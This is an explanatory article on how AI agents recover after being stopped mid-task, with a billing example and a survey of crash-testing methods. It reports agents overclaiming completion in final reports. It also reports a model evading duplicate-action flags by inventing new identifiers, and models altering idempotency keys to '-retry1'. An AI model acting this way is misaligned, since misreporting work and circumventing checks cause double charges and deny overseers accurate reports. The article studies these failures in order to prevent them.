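# Testing whether AI agents recover safely after being stopped mid-task

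## What happens when an AI agent is stopped in the middle of a task?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a program called the harness, with tools for acting on other computer systems. The model only takes in and produces text. The harness sends it the conversation so far and checks the reply for a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, edit a file or contact a service. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, finds this loop in most agents, from coding agents to personal assistants.

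Some tool calls only read information, while others have side effects, which are changes outside the agent such as a charge, an email or an edited file. Interruptions matter because of these side effects. A user whose chatbot stops halfway through an answer can ask again and lose only a minute, but if an agent is stopped just after charging a credit card, the charge stands, and whatever replaces the agent has to account for it.

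Long tasks make such interruptions likely. The running example in Prakash is an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods.

### How a run ends early

Agents in production commonly run in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Docker is a common tool for running containers, and Kubernetes manages them across many machines. Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) point out in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* that these platforms treat containers as disposable. Stopping one is part of normal operation. How much warning the agent gets depends on the kind of stop.

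In a planned stop, such as one to install a new version, the platform sends the program a termination signal, waits for a grace period, and then kills whatever is still running. Docker waits ten seconds by default. Kubernetes waits thirty, according to its *Pod Lifecycle* documentation. A harness can use this time to finish the current tool call and save its progress, but ten seconds is short for an agent. The production server for LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, allows up to 180 seconds for running work to finish, so with the default setting Docker can kill the server long before it is done. The signal also goes only to the first process in the container, so a harness that runs underneath another program may never receive it.

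A crash gives no warning, and neither does a serious shortage of memory. When a Linux machine runs out of memory, the operating system's out-of-memory killer picks a process and ends it. Kubernetes tries to evict programs from the machine before that point. According to Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction*, the default threshold on Linux is 100 mebibytes of free memory, and below it the grace period is zero, even if the operator configured a longer one. Kubernetes also kills a container that fails its periodic health check, so it can kill a harness that has only hung.

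Hosting services also impose time limits. Amazon's service for running agents ends a session after 15 idle minutes, after eight hours in total, or when the session appears unhealthy, according to AWS's *microVMs*. On dedicated machines, AWS allows up to 14 days. The shutdown takes at most 15 seconds, according to AWS's *runtime lifecycle settings*. A later request with the same session ID gets a fresh environment, so the caller can mistake it for the old session, whose memory is gone.

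An agent can also be stopped because the machine it runs on fails or is taken back by its owner. If a machine fails, Kubernetes deletes the agent's pod (a unit of one or more containers) rather than moving it, and relies on other components to create a near-identical replacement, possibly on another machine. Amazon also rents out spare capacity as "spot" machines, which it can take back at any time. According to AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices*, Amazon tries to give two minutes' warning but does not guarantee it.

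An operator who stops an agent by hand normally triggers the same signal and grace period as a planned stop. If the operator force-deletes the pod, however, Kubernetes removes it from its records immediately, without waiting for confirmation that the program has ended. The old process may keep running indefinitely, and if a replacement starts during that time, two agents work on the same task at once.

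The harness may also time out on a single tool call while the agent keeps running. The outcome of that call is then as unclear as it would be after a crash. Tests that only withhold a tool's reply reproduce this situation, but not the losses caused by killing the agent.

### What survives a stop

A resumed run depends on state in four places: the old process's memory, the saved session or checkpoint, the working files, and the outside systems the agent acted on.

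A stopped agent loses whatever it held only in process memory. *Quine* (2026) describes a design that runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes. When a process ends, the contents of the model's context window and any intermediate results are lost, but files remain. More is lost when several agents work together, as they can in the coding agent Claude Code. According to *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), stopping a Claude Code session removes the helper agents, their coordination data in memory, and anything a helper held only in its own context. In older releases, the helpers' entries in a team directory remained, so later runs had to deal with teammates that no longer existed.

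A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's progress from which a run can continue. Its usefulness depends on where and how often the harness saves it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that a run is lost with its container if the whole agent is inside it, but a new process can reconstruct the run if the harness writes every model call, tool call and result to a log stored elsewhere. Anthropic built its hosted agents with such a log so that nothing in the harness needs to survive a crash. LangGraph saves a checkpoint between steps, and when a run resumes, it repeats everything after the last checkpoint, including tool calls.

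Checkpoints also differ in what they save. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems and found three types of checkpoint. Some save the framework's own records, such as the conversation and the list of pending steps. Others save the project files, and a few save an entire virtual machine with its running processes. After a restore, the agent's records and files may come from different moments. The coding agent Cline, for example, lets a user restore earlier files and keep the current conversation, or restore the earlier conversation and keep the current files. In the first case, the agent can have a record of edits that the files no longer contain.

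Working files survive only some kinds of stop. Mastouri and colleagues note that a Docker restart keeps the files inside the container. Replacing the container discards them, but named volumes, which are stored outside the container, survive both. Kubernetes restarts a container by replacing it, and a volume tied to the pod lasts only as long as the pod.

When an agent is stopped, the changes it has already made to outside systems remain. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo them, even if the checkpoint is a snapshot of the whole machine. Wu and colleagues' model of recovery assumes that the outside world does not roll back with the agent.

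| What happens | Process memory | Files inside the container | Checkpoint | Outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker restarts the same container after a crash or stop | Lost | Kept | Kept if on disk | Keep every effect |
| The platform replaces the container | Lost | Lost | Kept if on a lasting volume or in a database | Keep every effect |
| The machine fails | Lost | Lost | Kept if stored off the machine | Keep every effect |
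| A hosting service ends the session | Lost | Lost | Kept if stored outside the session | Keep every effect |

### Three charges, a ticket and an email

Suppose an agent must charge customers A, B and C $100 each, open a ticket that records the three charges, and email a summary to the finance manager. The harness saves a checkpoint after each tool call returns. The agent charges A and the harness saves a checkpoint, but then something kills the agent around the time of the charge to B.

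The two naive ways to restart are for the harness to give the agent the whole task again or to resume from the last checkpoint. Neither involves checking the payment service before acting.

| Moment of the kill | Customers charged so far | Last checkpoint | Result of starting over | Result of resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request to charge B goes out | A | A done | A pays twice | Correct |
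| After the charge, before the reply arrives | A, B | A done | A and B pay twice | B pays twice |
| After the reply, before the harness saves it | A, B | A done | A and B pay twice | B pays twice |
| After the harness saves it | A, B | A and B done | A and B pay twice | Correct |

Starting over goes wrong at every point, because A has already paid. Resuming does better, and both of its errors occur because the checkpoint doesn't show whether B has paid. A kill before the request, before the reply or before the save leaves the same checkpoint, "A done", although B still owes the money in the first case and has paid in the other two. The harness may have held the proof of payment in memory for a few milliseconds, but the process that replaces it has no access to that memory.

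Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, uses a finer division with a fifth point, when the request has left the agent but the service has not yet acted on it. This point is especially awkward because the restarted agent may look for a charge to B, find none and send another, and then the original request goes through as well. A request that takes effect after its sender has stopped waiting is called a late commit.

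Saving earlier does not solve the problem. Suppose the harness writes "B done" just before it sends the request. If the agent is killed between the two, it resumes at C and B's payment is never made. Jarmak treats both mismatches, an effect without a record and a record without an effect, as normal events that recovery has to handle.

Duplicate charges are harder to recognise when an agent restarts than when a conventional billing script does. The script would repeat the same requests in the same order, but a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the restarted agent might charge C first, describe the charges differently or combine steps.

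### At most once, at least once, exactly once

Engineers say a harness works *at most once* if it saves an action before sending it and never repeats a saved action, so B pays once or not at all. A harness works *at least once* if it repeats an action until it has saved a confirmation, so B eventually pays, but perhaps twice. The finance manager wants *exactly once*, where every required side effect happens and none happens more often than required. Changing the order of saving and sending cannot achieve this, since a kill can always fall between the two.

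Repeating an action is harmless if the action is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but charging $100 is not unless the payment service accepts an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to the request. If the service has already processed a request with that key, it returns the earlier result without charging again. Jarmak stresses that every retry of a job must use the same key, because the service would treat a request with a new key as a new charge. If the harness carries out each action at least once and the service honours the key, B is in effect charged exactly once. Durable execution, in which a restarted program skips the steps whose results it has recorded, still relies on the service to handle repeated requests safely when a call was in progress as the process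 stopped.

### The failures to test for

The double payment is a *duplicated effect*, as is a second ticket or a second email. The opposite failure is an *omitted effect*, where nobody charges C or sends the summary.

*Partial execution* means that only some of a group of actions that belong together took effect. For example, three charges without a ticket are a partial execution if the company's rules require a record for every charge. The charges may be correct, but they should not stand without that record. Depending on the rules, the right repair may be to complete the remaining actions or to undo the completed ones by compensation, a further action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund.

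Some damage comes from what the agent was holding when it was killed. If it had locked the billing batch so that nobody else would work on it, the killed process cannot release the lock, and its replacement may wait indefinitely. This leftover lock is called a *stale lock*. An *abandoned resource* is similar but costs money directly. Mastouri and colleagues point out that a kill runs no shutdown code, so a rented computing environment that the agent would have switched off at the end stays on.

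A *lost commitment* is harder to see from outside. For example, the finance manager may have told the agent, an hour before the crash, not to charge C until Friday. If that message existed only in process memory, the restarted agent charges C today. Wu and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which restoring an agent to its state before a payment can make a one-time approval available again after the agent has used it.

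An agent can also *overclaim* in its final report by saying the task is complete when an effect is missing or duplicated. For instance, its summary email might list three correct charges when B has paid $200. An overclaim makes every other failure worse because the person who could have corrected the error has no reason to look. Jarmak would treat an agent's "done" only as a signal to check the work, and would count the work as complete only on independent evidence.

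### What it means to recover safely

An agent recovers safely if, once the restarted run has ended, an inspection of the outside systems and of the agent's own report shows that:

- every required side effect has happened, and none has happened more often than required;
- no group of actions remains half-finished, because the agent has either completed it or compensated for the part that took effect;
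- no lock or paid resource from the old run remains without an owner;
- instructions, approvals and promises from before the stop still governed what the agent did after it;
- the report agrees with what the outside systems contain;
- wherever the agent could not establish whether an action had taken effect, it did not guess, but paused the affected work and gave the case to a person, along with what it had found out.

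The last item is an alternative to the ones before it, because a case handed to a person may still have an effect missing or a group half-finished. Sometimes no available evidence can show whether an action took effect, and guessing then risks a double charge or a missing one. Jarmak accepts three outcomes for an interrupted action: the run returns the result it had recorded earlier, reaches the same outside state as an uninterrupted run, or stops and declares the outcome unknown. In a small demonstration, Jarmak killed a workflow after it had asked for a code change to be merged but before it had recorded the answer. The naive version asked for the merge again and reported success without alerting anyone. A guarded version asked only once, sent one alert to a person and marked the workflow as failed. A test that scored only "task completed" would have rated the naive version higher, although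 a single demonstration gives no failure rate.

Agents can also escalate too often. An agent that asks for help after every restart will never charge anyone twice, but it is of little use. If the payment service offers a way to look up past charges, the agent should first try reconciliation, which means checking the outside system to find out which actions took effect. If the service's records show a completed charge to B, the agent knows the charge went through. Finding no charge is weaker evidence while a late commit is still possible. Even then, only B's charge and the ticket and email that depend on it have to wait for a person, and the agent can still charge C.

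## Why can a restarted agent not always tell what it has already done?

In the billing example, the restarted agent finds the checkpoint "A done" whether or not customer B has paid. This ambiguity arises because the charge happens in the payment service's database, while the harness records it in its own storage on another computer. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime that logs every event of a session, but even there a crash can occur after an action takes effect and before its result is recorded.

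If both writes went to the same database, a transaction could close the gap by making them succeed or fail together, but an agent that uses another company's payment service has no such transaction.

### What a record can settle

Saving the charge earlier only replaces a possible double payment with a possible missing one, but a harness can also write to the log twice. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends saving a call with side effects before its tool runs, and saving each result before showing it to anyone. If the log has no entry for B's charge after a restart, the request was never sent. If it has an entry with a result, the service answered. An entry without a result doesn't show whether the charge went through, because the harness may have stopped before sending the request, while the service was working on it, or after the service had finished.

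*Agent libOS* (2026), another runtime design, narrows this gap a little further. If the runtime can certify that it never began sending the request, it abandons the entry. Otherwise it treats the outcome as unknown, on the principle that a missing response, a timeout or a process terminating "never constitutes evidence of non-execution".

Until the agent finds out whether the charge went through, any action that depends on the outcome could be wrong. Besides a double charge and a missing one, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a third possible error, in which an agent that issues a refund to be safe pays B $100 for a charge that never happened.

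### Older versions of the problem

Computer scientists encountered this gap long before AI agents existed. In rollback recovery, a crashed program returns to a checkpoint and replays the inputs logged since then. Other programs that received its messages can roll back too, but the outside world can't. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) gives the examples of a printer, which cannot undo printing a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover money it has dispensed.

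Before a program sends output to such a device, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which it sent the output, whatever fails later. This is the *output-commit problem*, which the survey credits to a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini. Their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* (Google Patents), solves it by holding the output back. In one example, a message to a printer must wait because it depends on an earlier message that another part of the system has not yet saved to disk.

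Holding output back prevents a program from recovering to a state that doesn't account for what it sent, but it doesn't reveal whether the output arrived. Between programs inside Strom and Yemini's system, this hardly matters, because messages carry sequence numbers. A restored program replays its inputs and sends the same messages with the same numbers, and the receivers discard any they already have. This works only if the receivers check the numbers and the program is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same behaviour. An outside payment service checks for duplicates in a similar way only if its designers built that in.

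Trofimov and Novikov point out that when a crash leaves a database transaction in doubt, the participants run a recovery protocol that eventually settles it, but a third-party tool runs no such protocol with the agent. An unknown outcome therefore stays unknown until the tool offers some way to resolve it.

A more reliable network wouldn't help either. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions can only work completely with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a receipt for every message it delivered. Applications found little use for these receipts, because the receiving computer could still fail before acting on the message. The sender needs a reply from the receiving application confirming that it has done the job. If that reply is lost or late and the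 sender tries again, the network handles the retry as a new message, and only the application can recognise it as a duplicate. For an agent's charge, that application is the payment service, and the request must include something that identifies the charge.

### Different histories, same evidence

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gives this ambiguity a precise definition. A request has one of five hidden outcomes: it never runs, it runs on time, it runs late, it runs in part, or it runs more than once. The agent sees only the response, which may be a timeout, and whatever it later reads from the service. Two outcomes *s* and *s′* are *observation-equivalent* for a response *o* if:

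- the response is equally likely under both, or P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*);
- every read made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both.

After a timeout, an agent cannot tell whether its request never ran, ran but the reply was lost, or is still in flight. If the charge went through and only the reply was lost, the agent can find it by looking up B's charges once the service's records show it. But while a request is still in flight, no lookup can show whether it will eventually run.

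After a timeout, an agent that kept running can still tell that it sent a request, and roughly when. A restarted agent can tell this only if the harness saved that information, and it also has to consider that the old process may have died before sending anything.

Because the evidence is the same in each case, a retry can turn out well and still have been a mistake. If the agent charges B again without checking, and the original request happens to have been lost, B pays only once, but by luck. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how models decide whether to retry after a timeout, counts an unjustified retry as an error even if it causes no duplicate.

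### Why checking before retrying is not enough

Li proves that a restarted agent cannot always recover safely by looking up B's charges and sending the request again only if it finds none.

The proposition concerns a write that is not idempotent and accepts no idempotency key. The request times out at *t*₀, and then either never runs or runs late, at *t*₀ + δ. Lookups may lag by λ, showing only effects at least that old. Suppose a recovery policy acts only on what the agent observes and is certain to complete the task within time *T* whenever the request was lost. If the request is late instead, the policy is certain to produce a duplicate for every δ greater than *T* + λ.

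The proof compares the two worlds. If the request was lost, the only way to complete the task is to send it again, so the policy resends it by *t*₀ + *T*. If the request is late, every lookup up to that moment gives the same result as in the other world, because the original has not landed yet. The policy sees only these results, so it resends the request here too, and the original then lands as well.

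Here is how this plays out for B's charge, with no lag in the lookup:

| Time | What the agent observes or does | Charges to B if the original was lost | Charges to B if the original is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The request times out | 0 | 0 |
| 20 s | It looks up B's charges and finds none | 0 | 0 |
| 30 s | It sends the charge again, and the service confirms it | 1 | 1 |
| 90 s | It has moved on to customer C | 1 | 2 |

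The agent did the same thing in both columns, but this was only correct in one. Checking ten times before the 30-second mark would have made no difference. The agent could check again after 90 seconds and refund the extra charge, but Li still counts this as a duplicate because the customer was charged twice. In Li's benchmark, LIMBO, leading models produced a duplicate in more than half of the cases with a late commit.

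The proposition covers only policies that are certain to finish the task if the request was lost. An agent may instead stop and hand B's charge to a person, who may be able to get information from the payment company that the lookup doesn't provide. It can also wait, if it knows how long a request can stay in flight.

### What waiting costs

Suppose the payment service guarantees that a request takes effect within 120 seconds of the timeout or not at all. The agent then waits until 120 seconds after the timeout to check whether the charge exists before deciding whether to retry. If the original request took effect at 90 seconds, the agent finds the charge and doesn't send another. If there is still no charge, the original request can no longer take effect, and a retry is safe.

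In general, for a known bound Δ, the agent has to wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ. It can stop early if the charge appears, so it waits the full time when the request was lost. The wait could be longer for the summary email, because the search of sent mail in LIMBO lags by 120 seconds. With a 120-second bound on delivery, the agent would have to wait four minutes before sending the email again. That delay is tolerable in a billing job, especially if the agent can charge C in the meantime.

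After a crash, the agent may not know when the old process sent its request. It can count from its own restart instead, as long as the old process is really dead. If an operator force-deleted the old process's pod but the process is still running, it can send new requests at any time, and the bound on old requests doesn't cover those.

According to Li, the larger difficulty is that few services document such a bound. An agent that guesses one can miss any request delayed for longer than its guess, and a few requests may take far longer than is typical. Li models this with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The share of late requests that land within a wait of *w* seconds is then ln(*w*/40) / ln(180). A wait of 120 seconds covers only 21% of them, and each doubling of the wait adds another 13 percentage points. An hour covers about 87% in the model,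 but it covered 82% in the sample Li drew.

Li's delays last at most two hours, so an agent that knew this could wait them out. If delays have no upper limit, no finite wait is long enough to ensure that every late request has arrived.

### Why one key is enough

With an idempotency key, the agent doesn't need to know which history occurred. Li's other proposition assumes that the service carries out each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then resend the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement, and the effect happens exactly once under all five hidden outcomes.

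Every copy of the request carries the same key, including the original still in transit and any copy the network delivers twice, so at most one takes effect. Repeating the request until the service acknowledges it ensures that at least one does. In the timed example, the agent can retry at 30 seconds without looking anything up. The service charges B, and when the original arrives at 90 seconds, it recognises the key and makes no second charge.

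The proof relies on assumptions that can fail in practice. The agent must have attached the key to its first attempt, because a service cannot match a retry to an earlier request that had no key. For a restarted agent, the harness must also have saved the key before sending the request, or the key is lost when the process stops. The service must keep a record of the key for as long as an old copy of the request could still arrive.

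The service also has to store the key correctly. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design in which the service records the key, which identifies the request, in the same transaction as the effect. If the transaction succeeds, the service answers a repeated request with the original receipt. If it fails, neither the key nor the effect is saved, so a retry can go ahead.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines a system that decides whether agents' calls are allowed and records each decision. In one test run, the database crashed just after saving a record, and the client received an error even though the record had been saved. The system used a separate transaction to mark keys as used, and any error released the key. From reading the code, the researchers concluded that a retry with the same key would have created a second record, although they never observed this.

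The service also needs to return the earlier result, because if it silently drops the repeat, B pays only once but the agent still doesn't know what to put in its report. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) makes the same distinction between suppressing a duplicate and recovering from a crash.

### What a language model adds

A conventional billing program can easily reuse a key because it can compute the key from the invoice number, and will compute the same one after a restart. But if an agent's harness saved nothing about the charge to B, the model has to write the request again and may write it differently.

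Part of the reason is that hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way providers process many users' requests together. A local model handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed did give exactly the same answers. But this requires an identical prompt, and the prompt may differ after a restart if the harness adds the current date or a note about the interruption.

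Variation in the arguments of an agent's tool calls may not matter in an uninterrupted run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks and found no significant link between this variation and whether they succeeded. After a restart, the same variation can make two requests for the same charge look like requests for different charges. In a small experiment in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), all ten runs that restored an agent to a checkpoint from before a payment produced a duplicate payment, although the simulated bank checked for repeated request identifiers.

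One way to match the requests is to derive the key from the content of the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. The key changes if the restarted agent labels B's charge "October invoice" instead of "Invoice 204", or if the retry falls into the next block of time.

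*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) checked how well matching by content would have worked on recorded runs. In these runs, the agents' code had failed partway through, after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agents, which had not been killed, had written new code to continue. The agent duplicated something in 20 of the recoveries, and a key based on the exact arguments would have matched every harmful action in 14 of those. The key would have failed, for instance, when an agent created copies of the same address under new names.

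Looser matching would have caught a few more, but content keys also match actions that are supposed to happen twice. In 30 of the recorded cases, they would have matched repeats that the task required, such as putting a product back into a shopping cart after the agent emptied it. In the billing example, B might owe $100 twice.

The alternative is to let the model choose the key. Trofimov and Novikov tried this with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in 17 of the recorded cases and found no detectable reduction in harm. In one version, they assigned identifiers to the completed actions themselves. Three times, the software flagged a conflict when the model tried to repeat finished work, and each time the model got around it by using a new identifier. The test used only one small model and one prompt, so it can't show how often this happens in general. Trofimov and Novikov also cite Rubicon,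 a study of agents after crashes, which found newly generated keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. In LIMBO, some models added "-retry1" to the old key, so the service treated it as a new one.

Reusing the key doesn't solve the problem either if the model rewrites the rest of the request. LIMBO's billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, so it rejects a request that repeats a key with different parameters. This prevents B from being charged twice, but the agent gets an error instead of the original result.

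A better approach, drawn from rollback recovery, is to save anything unpredictable before acting on it. In what Elnozahy and colleagues call pessimistic logging, a program safely stores each unpredictable event before anything outside the program can see its effects. For an agent, the unpredictable event is the model's reply. If the harness saves the reply, with the full request and its key, before running the tool call, it can send exactly the same request after a restart without calling the model again. Some runtimes assign and store keys in this way. If the model nevertheless writes a new request to charge B $100, the harness still has to determine whether it is the old charge in different words or a second one that B owes.

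## How do engineers test whether distributed systems survive crashes?

Databases, file systems and payment services crash too, and engineers have spent decades developing ways to test whether they recover. Most of these methods rely on fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose. A tester runs a program, kills it or breaks something it depends on, lets it recover and then inspects what it left behind. The methods differ mainly in how they choose when to cause the failure and how they decide whether the program recovered correctly.

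### Bugs in code that rarely runs

Recovery code runs only after something goes wrong, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed for years. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning most or all users lost service or data.

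Yuan and colleagues traced 92% of the catastrophic failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. The programs had detected the errors, but their responses made things worse. Some error handlers were empty, and others contained only a comment such as "TODO". The researchers then wrote Aspirator, which checks source code for such mistakes without running it. It found 143 new bugs and bad practices that developers have since fixed or confirmed.

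Almost all of the failures could be reproduced with three machines or fewer. According to Bieniusa (2019), in *Programming Distributed Systems*, most also needed no more than three input events and occurred every time those events came in the right order. A small test setup can therefore expose most of these bugs if the tester finds the right events. The sample is biased, though, because it includes only failures that users noticed and reported.

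*An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Gao et al., 2018) analyses the cause, trigger, impact and fix of 103 crash recovery bugs from ZooKeeper, Hadoop MapReduce, Cassandra and HBase. A tool like Aspirator would help less with these bugs, since recovery code can handle every error and still restore the wrong state.

In *FATE and DESTINI*, Gunawi, Do and colleagues reviewed more than 1,300 issues that the developers of HDFS, a distributed file system, had recorded over four years. They found 91 serious problems in recovering from hardware failures. Most of the protocols anticipated some failures, but not every possible one. Apart from the researchers' own submissions, only three reports involved more than one failure at a time, and most of those came from live deployments rather than systematic tests.

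### A two-write example

Suppose the payment service from the billing example keeps its balances in files. It has to move $100 from B's account, which holds $200, to the company's account, which holds $500. A crash between the two changes must not lose money or create it, so the service first writes its intention to a log:

1. Write "B = 100, company = 600" to the log.
2. Flush the log, which forces it out of memory and onto the disk.
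3. Set B's balance to $100.
4. Set the company's balance to $600.
5. Flush both balances.
6. Delete the log.

When the service restarts, its recovery code checks for a complete log. If there is one, the code sets both balances to the logged values. This is idempotent, so it does no harm if the balances were already correct. If there is no complete log, the code leaves the balances unchanged.

Suppose the programmer forgot step 2. Until a program asks for a flush, the operating system can hold the program's writes in memory and put them on the disk in any order.

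| Crash comes after | Balances after recovery, with the flush | Worst case without the flush |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Both old or both new | Both old or both new |
| Step 3 | B $100, company $600 | B $100, company $500: $100 has vanished |
| Step 4 | B $100, company $600 | Only one of the two balances has changed |
| Step 5 | B $100, company $600 | B $100, company $600 |
| Step 6 | B $100, company $600 | B $100, company $600 |

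The crash after step 3 is the first to expose the bug. B's new balance may have reached the disk while the log had not, so the recovery code finds no log and leaves the $100 missing. A crash after step 4 can also expose it, but only in some cases. At that point three writes are waiting in memory, and any of the eight possible combinations may have reached the disk. Only two of them leave the balances wrong, because they include exactly one new balance and no log.

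Killing the payment service's process would not reveal the missing flush, because the operating system would keep running and eventually write everything to disk. To find the bug, a tester has to cut the power at the right moment or construct the disk contents that a power cut could leave.

### Trying every crash state

Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014), in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, took the second approach with a tool named ALICE. The user supplies starting files, a workload for the application to run, and a script that checks the result. ALICE runs the workload once and records the application's system calls (its requests to the operating system). It splits each call into the smallest changes that could reach the disk separately and works out which must come before others. From these it builds many possible crash states and runs the checking script on each.

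ALICE tries only some of the combinations. It stops after each call in turn, applies single calls only partly, and skips one call while applying a later one. The last test would catch the missing flush above, because it would produce a disk with B's new balance but no log.

The checker's result can depend on what the program printed before the crash. In one example, a workload adds an entry to a database, requests a flush and prints "Done". If the crash came after "Done" was printed, the database must contain the entry afterwards. If it came earlier, the entry may be missing, but it must not be damaged.

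ALICE tested 11 widely used applications, including databases and the version control system Git, and found 60 places where correct recovery depended on some behaviour of the file system. Seven of the applications had trouble recovering when writes reached the disk out of order. About half of the 60 could cause failures on Linux file systems in use at the time. The rest depended on Pillai and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic assumptions about what a file system might do, so the total is not a count of failures that users would have seen.

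ALICE can only find problems that the workload triggers and the checker recognises. Writing the checker can also be a lot of work. The one for Git took about 500 lines, partly because it had to carry out the repairs a normal user would try, such as removing a leftover lock file.

The file system underneath can have recovery bugs too. Mohan, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing*, tested for these with two programs, ACE, which generates workloads, and CrashMonkey, which simulates crashes. CrashMonkey records everything a workload writes to the disk, then replays the writes up to the end of a flush and stops, as if the power had failed. It lets the file system recover and compares the flushed files with a reference copy from a clean shutdown. It also tries to change the recovered files and directories, because a directory can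 look intact but be impossible to delete.

Since the number of possible workloads is infinite, Mohan and colleagues had to limit which ones they tested. They studied 26 bugs users had reported over five years and found that 24 needed no more than three main operations on an empty file system. All 26 appeared after a flush. ACE therefore generated workloads of up to three operations on a few files, and CrashMonkey simulated crashes only at flushes.

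The two programs tested 3.37 million workloads per file system in two days on 65 machines. They reproduced 24 of the 26 known bugs and found 10 new ones in the Linux file systems btrfs and F2FS. Seven of the new bugs had been in Linux since 2014. One of the new bugs could make btrfs lose both the old and new versions of a file during a replacement. This happened only if the workload had also flushed an unrelated file in the same directory, a condition that a developer writing tests by hand would be unlikely to think of.

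The limits that make this search possible also cause it to miss some bugs. One of the two known bugs it missed appears only when a file already has 3,000 links. As first published, CrashMonkey also never simulated a crash in the middle of an operation or reordered writes, because an operation that makes *n* writes could leave up to 2ⁿ disk states. Mohan (2021), an extended version of the work, adds a mode that replays subsets of the writes.

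### Crashing one machine among many

When one machine in a distributed system crashes, the others keep running and have to detect the crash and work around it. A test therefore has to control which machine fails and what the others are doing at the time. FATE, the first of the two tools that Gunawi and colleagues built, injects failures at I/O points, where a program reads from or writes to a disk or the network. At these points, a machine changes something outside its own memory or receives new information.

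FATE gives each possible failure an identifier that combines the place in the code, the machine, the type of message or file, and the kind of failure, such as a crash or a broken network link. It then runs the same workload repeatedly, injecting a failure it has not tried before, until none is left. The tester doesn't need to guess which moments are dangerous, because the list of failures comes from the program's own behaviour.

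The number of tests grows quickly once a run can contain more than one failure. For an HDFS operation that adds data to a file, trying every pair of crashes at certain disk operations took 1,199 runs. Three bugs caused all 116 failures. Gunawi and colleagues then grouped first crashes by the recovery actions that followed them, and tested second crashes on one example from each group. This found the same three bugs in 112 runs, though the method could miss bugs in principle.

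The second tool, DESTINI, checks whether the system recovered correctly. Testers write rules that compare what should be true with what happened. One rule for HDFS raises an error if a machine that should hold a valid copy of the data doesn't have one when a write finishes. DESTINI uses the messages between machines to determine which ones should hold a copy, and removes a machine from the list if FATE crashes it during the transfer. It uses the files that machines create and rename to determine which ones do hold a copy.

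The timing of the check matters as much as the rule. HDFS normally spreads copies of data across at least two racks of machines, so that the data survives the loss of one. If a network fault cuts off the other racks, HDFS can temporarily put every copy in the same rack, and a check at the end of the write would rightly find no error. Once the network is working again, HDFS should move a copy to another rack, but the program responsible counted the copies and ignored their locations. DESTINI caught the bug with a second check, made after FATE had repaired the network and waited for all background work to finish.

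Gunawi and colleagues used 74 rules of about five lines each to find 16 new bugs in HDFS, seven of which required design changes. They would have missed any bug that didn't break a rule. FATE also doesn't change the order of disk and network operations, so it can miss bugs that depend on an unusual order.

### Finding the failures that matter

Chaos engineering runs these experiments on systems that customers are using. *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) describes how Netflix injects failures into its live service to check that customers can still watch videos. A live system has the real traffic, software versions and configuration, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Because mistakes affect real customers, Netflix can limit an injected failure to a small share of requests.

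Engineers often pick failures at random or rely on experts' intuition. Random choice is simple, but it wastes most experiments on failures the system can easily tolerate, and it rarely finds a harmful combination. Experts can find such combinations in the parts of the system they know, but every part needs its own expert.

Lineage-driven fault injection chooses the failures by working backwards from a success. It starts with a good outcome, traces everything that contributed to it, and asks what could have prevented it. Suppose a web page loads because a front-end service got its data from a cache, and that a slower database could have supplied the data instead. The page can then load in two ways:

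- the front end and the cache both work;
- the front end and the database both work.

The smallest sets of failures that block both ways of loading the page are the front end alone, or the cache and the database together. The tester would learn nothing new from crashing only the cache. In general, the method represents the known ways to succeed as a logical formula and uses a solver to find the sets of failures that would block all of them. The tester then injects one of those sets. If the system fails to produce the outcome, the test has found a weakness. If it still succeeds, it must have another way to produce the outcome, and the method adds this to the formula.

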